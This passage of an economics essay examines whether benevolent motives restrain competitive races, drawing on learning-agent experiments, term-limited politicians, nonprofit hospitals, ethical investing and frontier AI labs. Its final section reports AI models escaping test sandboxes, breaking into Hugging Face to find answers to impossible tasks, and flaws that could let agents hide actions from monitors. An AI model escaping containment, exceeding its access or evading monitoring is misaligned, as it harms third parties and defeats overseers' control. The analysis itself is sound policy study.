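Later experiments used groups whose members could differ. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 programs, which played five at a time. The two games were like those that Willis and colleagues used, one about not overharvesting apple patches and the other about keeping a river clean. Players could also punish each other, at a small loss to themselves.

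Each program had a target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle. At 0° it was trained only to increase its own reward, at 45° to equalize rewards, and at 90° to leave everything to the others. The table gives the group's average total reward after training.

| Population | Apple patches | River cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
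| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

Moderate concern accomplished little, and in the river game almost nothing. Moderate concern here meant a 45° target, which differs from an α. A program meets that target when everybody earns the same, even if nobody earns much, and it loses reward when others earn more than it does. It is closer to the people who dislike inequality than to the partial benefactors of Edgeworth's theory. Willis and colleagues' programs, which shared actual rewards, needed an α of no more than about 0.5 to cooperate, so the 45° result probably understates what moderate concern can do.

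Too much selflessness created a different problem, inequality. In the apple game, a few programs in the populations at 90° collected most of the apples, and the rest worked to provide them. On the scale McKee and colleagues used to measure equality, from 0 to 1, these populations scored 0.29, compared with 0.76 for the mixed ones averaging 75°. In the river game, the mixed populations were more equal and more than three times as productive.

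They credit diversity for this, but their comparison can't show whether diversity was the cause, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations did slightly better, but the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs.

Within a mixed population, the more benevolent programs, those with higher targets, left more of the last apples in a patch alone, kept further away from other players and cleaned more of the river. They also went to clean before apples became scarce. The less benevolent programs in the group also benefited.

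### When selfish learners lose out

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) found that benevolent learners can gradually replace selfish ones. They simulated pairs playing repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up 1 so that the other player gains 2. A player's strategy consisted of its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. Each player occasionally tried a small change to its strategy and kept it if it served the player's objective.

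A selfish learner kept changes that raised its own payoff. The alternative, a learner with two objectives, mostly tried to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs were close and to make the payoffs more equal when they were far apart.

Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs. When only one was selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating. Suppose both learners in such a pair start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the unselfish learner tries to raise their combined payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally, which loses it a little. If the selfish learner starts to pull ahead, the unselfish one gives fairness more weight and keeps changes that stop the exploitation. It ends up cooperating in response to cooperation, and the selfish learner then earns more by cooperating too.

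McAvoy and colleagues also tested the two objectives separately. A learner that only maximised the total payoff, equivalent to an α of 1, usually ended up always cooperating with a partner that never did. One that aimed only for equality got equal but low payoffs. Neither objective worked well alone, which supports the earlier result that moderate or conditional goodwill can restrain a selfish rival better than unconditional goodwill.

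Which kind of learner spread through a population depended on how many attempts to improve the learners made before they reproduced according to their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 attempts, the selfish learners won. After about 60, the others took over even if they were rare at first. Selfish learners could avoid being displaced in some games where they already reached efficient results without help, such as games where the best arrangement is to take turns.

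The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer. The computer used either a generous strategy or one designed to take the larger share of any gain. People would have earned the most by cooperating every time against either strategy. Cooperation began at 31% in both cases, then rose to 85% against the generous strategy but only 33% against the greedy one. When people knew they were playing a computer, the difference disappeared.

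People gave up money rather than be treated unfairly, as they do when they reject low offers in the ultimatum game, and partial benevolence can't explain this. A company's restraint may be similarly fragile if its managers come to think that a rival is profiting from it.

### From a £2 prize to a research budget

In theory, the small stakes matter less than one might think, though they are the most obvious objection to applying these results to billion-dollar investments. The thresholds for α are ratios of gains to losses, so scaling every payoff equally leaves them unchanged. If every payoff in the AI race were a billion times larger, the rival would still lose slightly more from the unsafe step than the player gained, and the player would still need an α of about 0.87 to forgo it.

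The objection is stronger if people's restraint comes from something other than α. Suppose a participant plays Safe because doing so feels worth £1 to her. That £1 matters in a race for £2 but is negligible in a race for £2 billion, so she would hold back only in the first. A player with an α of 0.9 would hold back in both. The two players behave the same way at laboratory stakes, so kindness in the laboratory probably overstates how much restraint would survive in a large company.

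Researchers recruit students and online volunteers for these experiments and assign them to a competition, whereas founders choose to enter one, and their reasons for entering may also affect how they compete. Few of the experiments include anyone who answers to investors or a board.

Learning programs learn to cooperate over many repetitions, and in the simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, selfishness won if success had to come quickly. A company may choose the size of a data centre only a few times before a race is over, so it can't try a small unilateral cut sixty times to see whether its rival eventually responds.

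An experiment could test the question more directly than the AI race did. Researchers could first use real money to measure how much each participant cares about a rival and about strangers, then match participants at random in a race where a disaster takes money from a third party. By varying whether players knew each other's measured α, they could separate the effect of benevolence from that of a reputation for it. They could also let some players believe that their own technology was safer, since theory predicts that caring more will speed people up in that case.

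## Field evidence from final-term politicians, nonprofit hospitals and ethical investors

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't set the payoffs or measure α directly, so they look for cases where an incentive changes while people's motives presumably stay the same, or where organisations with different declared purposes face the same incentive. Most of this evidence comes from politicians, hospitals and investors. None of them is in a winner-take-all race, although nonprofit hospitals do compete with for-profit companies.

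### Governors who can't run again

In Besley's model, the prospect of re-election disciplines self-interested officials. A term limit removes that prospect but leaves the official's own motives, the courts, the press and any plans for a later career.

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, compared American governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending were higher, and state income was lower, under governors in their last term. The effect on taxes and spending appeared when the governor was a Democrat. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives also strongly affected governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000.

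When Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect on taxes and spending had faded, and they couldn't say why. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, offer an explanation. In the 1950s most governors with a term limit could serve only one term, but 14 states later switched to a limit of two. A governor in a second and last term has already won re-election and has had years to learn the job. In the states that switched, the researchers compared two groups with first-term governors who couldn't run again:

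| Outcome | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
| State's borrowing cost | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (not significant) |

The first column of results shows the effect of facing another election, and the second shows the effect of having survived one, which combines the removal of poor governors with the experience gained in office. Because the two effects are about equally large, a comparison that treats all last-term governors alike shows a smaller difference as second-term governors replace first-term ones among them.

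However, taxes and spending are poor measures of benevolence. Alt and colleagues count low spending as good performance because voters tend to punish governors who let spending grow quickly. But a governor who believes in public services might spend more after no longer facing re-election, out of concern for the people who use them.

### Brazilian mayors and the money they took

Theft is less ambiguous. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the reports on 476 municipalities to calculate the share of audited federal money that involved rigged purchasing, diverted funds or inflated invoices. The share was 5.5% under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, who could not seek a third consecutive term. After adjusting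 for differences between the mayors and their towns, they estimated the gap at 2.7 percentage points, or about US$55,000 per municipality.

Second-term mayors might take more because they are shrewder politicians or because they have had longer to learn how. When Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who later won re-election, the gap grew to 4 points. It was 3.8 points when the comparison was only with first-term mayors who had held the office before. Comparing towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won or lost gave gaps of 2.8 to 4.7 points, although some of these estimates were imprecise.

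Auditors also recorded mismanagement that voters rarely notice, such as storing medicines badly or spending a health grant on teachers' salaries. First-term and second-term mayors did about equally badly on this. If second-term mayors were more corrupt because they had more experience in office, they should have mismanaged more too. Ferraz and Finan accept that they can't entirely rule out experience as an explanation, but fear of losing votes fits the pattern better.

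The gap between first-term and second-term mayors measures how much voters restrain them. Evidence about mayors' motives has to come from their behavior in the last term. Auditors still found no corruption in more than nine tenths of the money then, which may be partly due to public spirit but may also reflect the risk of prosecution. In towns with a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors differed little, presumably because the prosecutor restrained both. Last-term mayors were therefore free of pressure from voters but still faced some enforcement, so their behavior doesn't show what they would do if nothing restrained them.

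### Recruiting people who want to help

Term-limit studies examine politicians already in office, whereas Gulzar and Khan (2025), in *Good Politicians*, tried to change who ran for election. Their experiment took place in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, which passed a law in 2013 creating elected village councils, according to the research network J-PAL. Gulzar and Khan told some citizens that a council seat was a chance to help others, and told other citizens that it was a source of respect and status.

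The appeal to helping others made people more likely to stand and more likely to win. A year later, policy in those villages was also closer to what citizens wanted. An earlier version of the study, *Motivating Political Candidacy and Performance*, reports that encouragement alone made randomly chosen citizens five times as likely to stand.

Random assignment makes it clear that the message caused the improvement, but the message could have worked in two ways. It may have attracted people with a higher α. Because it was public, it may also have set expectations of councillors, who may then have met them to avoid embarrassment. A company that recruits staff by advertising its mission could benefit from either effect. But village councils don't compete for villagers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the people it attracted would have behaved as well under competition.

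### Nonprofit hospitals and the price of a patient

American nonprofit hospitals are the closest field parallel to a company with a public mission in a commercial race. They can't distribute profits to owners, but they have considerable freedom to choose their services, and they often compete for patients with for-profit hospitals nearby.

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied a change in California that made treating low-income patients much more profitable. Nonprofit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones, and he concluded that the people running the nonprofits were no more altruistic. Government hospitals behaved differently because their owner adjusts its support when the hospitals' finances change, which economists call a soft budget constraint. The additional public spending did not improve poor patients' health.

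To see what the result implies for α, suppose treating a patient costs 10,000, is worth 12,000 to the patient, and earns the hospital 6,000 before the change and 11,000 after it.

| Hospital's α | Value it puts on the patient's benefit | Treats at a payment of 6,000? | Treats at a payment of 11,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | 2,400 | no | yes |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | yes | yes |

A hospital with an α of 0.5 was already treating the patient, so the higher payment doesn't change its decision. Hospitals with an α of 0 and 0.2 respond identically to the payment. Duggan's finding is therefore good evidence against a large difference in benevolence between the two kinds of private hospital, but a small difference could exist without affecting these decisions.

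### Services that lose money

Nonprofits seem more distinctive in the services they offer. Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, examined more than 30 services in American urban hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and found that the profitability of the services a hospital specialised in varied with its type of owner. Differences in objectives explained this better than differences in access to capital. According to Healthcare Dive, a later study by Horwitz and the economist Austin Nichols found that for-profit hospitals were much more likely than others to offer heart surgery, which is lucrative, and less likely to offer emergency psychiatry, HIV care, addiction treatment and other services that earn little.

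But the difference shrinks where for-profit hospitals are common. Horwitz and Nichols (2009), in *Hospital ownership and medical services*, found that the services nonprofits offer vary systematically with the mix of hospital ownership in their market. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of an earlier version, nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours were less likely to provide unprofitable services such as HIV treatment.

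Home nursing is a more telling case because its profitability rose and then fell. When it was most profitable, nonprofit hospitals surrounded by for-profits were more likely to offer it than other nonprofits were. When it became less profitable, some of Horwitz and Nichols's estimates show these hospitals dropping it faster than other nonprofits, and other estimates show no difference. A fixed feature of their towns, such as a wealthier population, would not easily explain why the same hospitals were keener on the service in only one of the periods.

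In *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), which covers 1988 to 2005, Horwitz and Nichols find the same two tendencies among rural hospitals. Nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services and responded less to changes in profitability. Nonprofits with more for-profit competitors offered fewer unprofitable services and more profitable ones.

Competition thus seems to make nonprofit and for-profit hospitals nearly alike in deciding whether to take on profitable work. They still differ in their willingness to keep a service that loses money, though less so where for-profits are common. The main threat to this conclusion is that for-profits choose where to open and may prefer places where few people need HIV care. Nonprofits in those places would offer less of it even without competitors.

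### Less money or less benevolence

If competition does cause the change, it could work in two ways. Suppose a nonprofit hospital's psychiatric unit loses 2 million a year and is worth 5 million to patients. The hospital wants to keep the unit open if its α is above 0.4, and it pays for the loss from a heart surgery department that earns 3 million. If a for-profit rival takes half the heart patients, that surplus falls to 1.5 million and the psychiatric unit closes, even if the hospital's α is 0.9.

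Alternatively, competition may lower α itself. In a second study of the California change, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), Duggan found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more to the new payments than other nonprofits. Financial constraints did not explain the difference. Differences between areas in the makeup of nonprofits' governing boards also supported the idea that for-profit neighbours make a nonprofit more profit-oriented.

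The models of races and contests treat α as fixed and derive its effect on investment. If Duggan is right, investment rivalry can also change α, because a board under commercial pressure may appoint different people or start to judge managers by different results. A company could then lose its public purpose without anyone deciding to abandon it. The evidence is indirect, since a board's composition is only a sign of what its members want.

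California Healthline's *For-Profit Conversions* describes a study of 17 for-profit acquisitions of Californian hospitals between 1980 and 1992. The researchers measured the care each hospital was never paid for in the three years before and after its sale, and found no uniform decline. That could mean that for-profit owners were more generous than critics expected, or that the nonprofits they bought had already been behaving like businesses. It is difficult to tell which, because the study covered only 17 hospitals and the buyers had chosen them.

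### Selling shares in a harmful company

Investors who sell their shares in a polluting company hope to make it invest less. For that to happen, the sale has to raise the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract investors. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) explain in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that others will buy the shares only at a lower price. The lower price means a higher cost of capital, so fewer of the company's projects are worth undertaking and it grows more slowly.

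The size of the effect depends on how large a discount the new owner needs. In a 2025 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment changes the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $44,000 a year on $1 billion of investment.

A simplified calculation shows why the number is so small. Suppose "clean" and "dirty" shares are equally risky and investors differ only in that ethical ones refuse to hold dirty shares. The gap that opens between the expected returns on the two groups is approximately

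2 × m × d × w/(1 − w) × (1 − ρ)

Here m is the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, d is the dirty companies' share of the market, w is the ethical investors' share of capital, and ρ is the correlation between the returns on clean and dirty shares. Berk and van Binsbergen put w below 2% and d at about a quarter, and find a very high ρ. With w at 2%, d at 25%, m at 6% and ρ at 0.93, the gap is about 0.4 basis points. It would be 5 basis points if ethical investors had 20% of all capital, and 21 basis points if they had half.

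The factor 1 − ρ reflects how readily ordinary investors replace ethical ones. When clean and dirty shares rise and fall together, ordinary investors hardly mind swapping one for the other, so they need little inducement to buy what ethical investors sell. These sales also leave the company with owners who care less about its conduct.

The estimate depends on who counts as an ethical investor. A trade group that promotes sustainable investing has a much higher figure. Using that figure gives an estimate of 8 basis points, according to *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

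Other researchers have found larger differences in actual returns. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 paper, *The Contributions of Betas versus Characteristics to the ESG Premium*, which scores companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Companies that scored one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or roughly 1.6 percentage points a year. A difference that large could affect a company's investments. However, badly rated companies may differ from others in ways unrelated to ethical investors, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen calculate only the effect of divestment.

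### Keeping the shares and voting

An ethical investor can also keep the shares and vote for cleaner production. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) use a theoretical model to show that voting achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. Selling shares and boycotting products achieve it only if everybody is significantly responsible.

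Such slight concern is enough because a shareholder bears only a small part of the cost. Suppose a company could spend 100 million to prevent 150 million of harm to outsiders. A sole owner would approve the spending only with an α of at least 0.67. A shareholder who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company would lose 1,000, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, would gain a net total of about 50 million. That shareholder would vote for the spending with any α above 1 in 50,000.

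If most investors are purely selfish, they win the vote, and selling works better than voting, though neither generally gives the best result. *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, adds that selling can leave society worse off than if every investor had been selfish, because an individual's reasons for joining a divestment campaign don't match its effects on others.

A vote also decides only what one company does. It prevents replacement in the stock market but not in the product market, so if a rival with selfish shareholders takes over the harmful business, the 150 million of harm still occurs.

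### Paying for what profit-seekers won't build

In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) assume that profit-seeking investors will supply any amount of capital at the market rate. This is the hardest case for an ethical investor, because withholding money then achieves nothing. They find that a socially responsible fund can still change what companies build, provided its mandate lets it accept a lower return in exchange for reducing harm. The fund has to measure that reduction against what would have happened if it had not invested.

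In their model, even an entrepreneur who cares about the harm may choose a dirty technology, because investors who want only profit will finance it on a larger scale. Suppose these investors would finance either 10 dirty plants or 5 clean ones. Each dirty plant earns the entrepreneur 4 million and causes 3 million of harm, while each clean one earns 3 million and causes none.

| Plan | Entrepreneur's profit | Harm to others | Value to an entrepreneur with an α of 0.5 |
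|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dirty plants | 40 million | 30 million | 25 million |
| 5 clean plants | 15 million | 0 | 15 million |
| 10 clean plants, 5 of them financed by an ethical fund | 30 million | 0 | 30 million |

This entrepreneur prefers a clean plant to a dirty one, but prefers 10 dirty plants to 5 clean ones. If the fund finances 5 more clean plants, the entrepreneur chooses clean plants, which prevents 30 million of harm. If the fund earns 2 million less than it could elsewhere, the investment is worthwhile if the fund gives the harm a weight of at least 1/15. A fund that considered only the harm done by companies it already owned would see no benefit, because somebody else would have owned the dirty plants.

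The profit-seekers still finance the first 5 clean plants, so the two kinds of capital work together. This theoretical result identifies what an ethical fund would need to do but does not estimate how many existing funds do it.

### Where the three settings agree

In all three settings, the effect of a public motive depends heavily on what happens to what the actor gives up. Money that a mayor declines to steal stays in the town's budget. If a nonprofit hospital keeps a psychiatric unit open, patients gain a service that its for-profit rivals are unlikely to have offered. When an ethical investor sells shares, someone else buys them within moments, so benevolence has the least effect in this case, even though the investor may care as much as the mayor or the hospital's managers do.

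Financial and electoral incentives also influenced people who had, or at least professed, public purposes. But none of the studies measured α. They inferred motives from term limits, forms of ownership or investment policies, which are only loosely related to how much anyone cares. For example, a mayor may stay honest out of fear, and a hospital may have become a nonprofit for tax reasons.

The hospital studies suggest that a mission-driven company in a race would probably expand as eagerly as its rivals when expansion was profitable. It would be more likely to differ from them in doing money-losing work that nobody else would do, such as testing whose benefits go mostly to outsiders. That work would be at risk as commercial rivals took away the income that paid for it.

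## The record of frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models are the real competitors most like A and B. They sell to the same customers, several of them declare a public purpose, and each has to decide how fast to develop new models. Some laws apply to them, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate and report on them, as Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). But that requirement doesn't limit what a company spends or how soon it trains its next model.

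### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its main duty was to humanity, and that it feared the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

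Keeping a promise to drop out could take a great deal of benevolence. Suppose OpenAI had a 40% chance of winning a prize worth 100. Dropping out would lose it 40 in expectation and gain its rival 40, so concern for the rival alone would be enough only if OpenAI valued the rival's gains as much as its own (α = 1). If dropping out also spared outsiders 120 of expected harm, an α of 0.25 towards the rival and outsiders would be enough, since 0.25 × 160 = 40.

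In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a sufficiently careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, but OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. A company that considers itself the most careful may never find one, so its belief that it should be the one to win could keep it racing without breaking the promise. OpenAI also argues in the charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, which is a reason to invest more.

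OpenAI also capped its shareholders' returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the cap as a way to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A cap can reduce investment even when α is 0, because it makes the prize smaller. In the lottery contest, if a cap cut A's prize from 100 to 40 and left B's at 100, A would spend about 8 instead of 25, and B would spend about 20. This assumes that whoever sets A's budget bases it on the shareholders' return.

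OpenAI has since changed its corporate form. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, the new structure makes a stock market listing possible, which would put the company under more pressure to make money for shareholders. OpenAI says its charitable foundation has an endowment of about $130 billion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had obtained concessions to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose. If the state can take OpenAI to court over those concessions, they are enforceable, unlike the charter.

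Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that a 2024 revision had reduced the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It leaves out the charter's promise to step aside for a rival (Euronews, 2026). Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not plainly withdrawn the promise.

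These changes don't prove that anyone at OpenAI cares less than before, since a mission statement is easy to write or edit and is therefore weak evidence of motives. But a rival deciding whether to compete less hard can't rely much on a promise that OpenAI has removed from one document and kept in another.

### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. It also set up a trust whose members hold no shares and can choose directors. These arrangements protect directors who want to give up profit for the public's sake, but don't specify how much the company should invest. Directors who think Anthropic is the safest developer may decide that the public purpose requires spending more.

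Anthropic made more specific commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into numbered safety levels, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised in the first version to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without the detailed warning-sign tests for level 4 that it had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4.

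In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Self-interest easily explains this, because a company without a pledge can keep up with its rivals. But a benevolent company might have done the same if it had come to believe that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful company, so the decision is weak evidence about Anthropic's α. It is better evidence about the pledge, because a company is most likely to withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it starts to hurt its business, which is also when the promise would have changed what the company did.

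### What the companies invest

Altman lists "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and pushing for data centres all over the world among the OpenAI habits that "look weird". He attributes them to a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the principles as also serving as a rationale for OpenAI's more unconventional business moves.

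By Altman's account, OpenAI's mission has not kept its spending low relative to its income. His reasoning matches the earlier contest in which rivals each spent 33.3 instead of 25 because they cared about customers who benefited from the spending.

Anthropic's record is less clear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that by September 2026 the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and estimated its potential market at $30 trillion. The profit could mean that Anthropic was holding back on investment, but it could equally mean that sales had grown faster than the company could spend.

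Their competitors also invest heavily. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Meta hired an Apple engineer with a pay package of more than $200 million, according to a Bloomberg report that Felstead cites. Google and Meta can fund AI from their advertising businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on.

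That difference makes spending relative to revenue a poor measure of motives. A young company with revenue of 20 that spends 40 looks four times as aggressive as an old one with revenue of 400 that spends 200, although it spends a fifth as much. Its ratio may be higher only because it expects its revenue to grow.

Companies' declared motives also vary too little to explain much. Felstead quotes Google DeepMind on building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", and Microsoft makes a similar commitment. If nearly every company professes a public purpose, there are hardly any without one to compare them with.

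The comparison also has a selection problem, because a company that cared enough about the danger to invest very little would no longer be at the frontier and so would not be included. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would invest at an α of 0 either. A unilateral slowdown is more informative, because the company gives something up at a known time and rivals can respond.

### The training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. The Russian magazine Profile reported in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* that the models found flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure, got online, and broke into Hugging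 Face to look for data that would help them find the answers.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Smaller runs continued.

The new monitoring may be a bigger burden on OpenAI than the pause was. Profile reports that OpenAI estimates the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. On a fixed budget, that would leave about 17% less for the models for as long as the monitoring lasts.

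Anthropic paused part of its training over the summer. It has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped all training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

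The pause therefore produced some real security work but left some doubts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

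An OpenAI with an α of 0 would also have had good reasons to pause. A company whose models attack other businesses can expect lawsuits, lost customers and pressure for regulation, and it can't safely sell an agent it can't contain. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them might sue.

The length of a pause could in principle distinguish selfish from benevolent motives. A selfish company would resume once another day's delay mattered more to it than its own remaining risk, while a benevolent one would also count the risk to others and wait longer. But outsiders don't know whether a selfish company would have paused for 5 days, 11 or 20.

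We can learn little from how rivals reacted to OpenAI's August slowdown. PYMNTS contrasted it with Meta speeding up, but 11 days is hardly enough time for a competitor to reorganise its research programme. Anthropic also paused, but it had incidents of its own to deal with, so its pause doesn't count as a response to OpenAI's restraint.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a model can cost more than a short training pause, because the company has already paid for the training and gives up the sales. But the company keeps what it learned and can sell a successor later. If releasing the model would have exposed customers to the kind of behaviour Hugging Face suffered, liability alone could justify the decision.

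### Calls for a slower race

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

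His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

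According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a product would not be enough in a race where the danger comes from what happens inside a laboratory, as it did in July.

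A selfish company can sincerely support a common limit. In the lottery contest with a prize of 100, two selfish rivals, A and B, each spend 25 and expect a payoff of 25. If A alone cut its spending to 10, B would spend about 22, and A's expected payoff would fall to about 22. If a common rule limited both to 10, each would expect 40. A would therefore campaign for the rule even though it would refuse to cut its spending alone.

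Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, companies have less reason to resist the plan, but supporting it reveals less about their motives. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf agrees that a race for market share is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes reactions ranging from suspicion that the essay was a marketing ploy before the share sale to the view that pacing is nowhere near enough.

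Antitrust law is another obstacle to an agreement between the companies. Competitors who jointly decide to produce less may be breaking it, while nothing penalises them for racing. Felstead explains that the possibility of prosecution can deter companies from working together on safety, even if they would win in court. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what is allowed, and Amodei's essay calls for government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting.

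According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself doesn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

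The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply.

Signing did not require any company to slow down or invest less. The four layers of control concern how a company supervises its models, so a company that adopts all of them can still double its spending on training. At the signing, Trump described a race with one winner and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*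 reports. Public confidence helps sales, so a company with an α of 0 would want it too.

Six rivals with different records all signed, so a signature doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The audits could be more informative if companies publish the results, because a careless company would then find it harder to appear careful.

### Anthropic's delay

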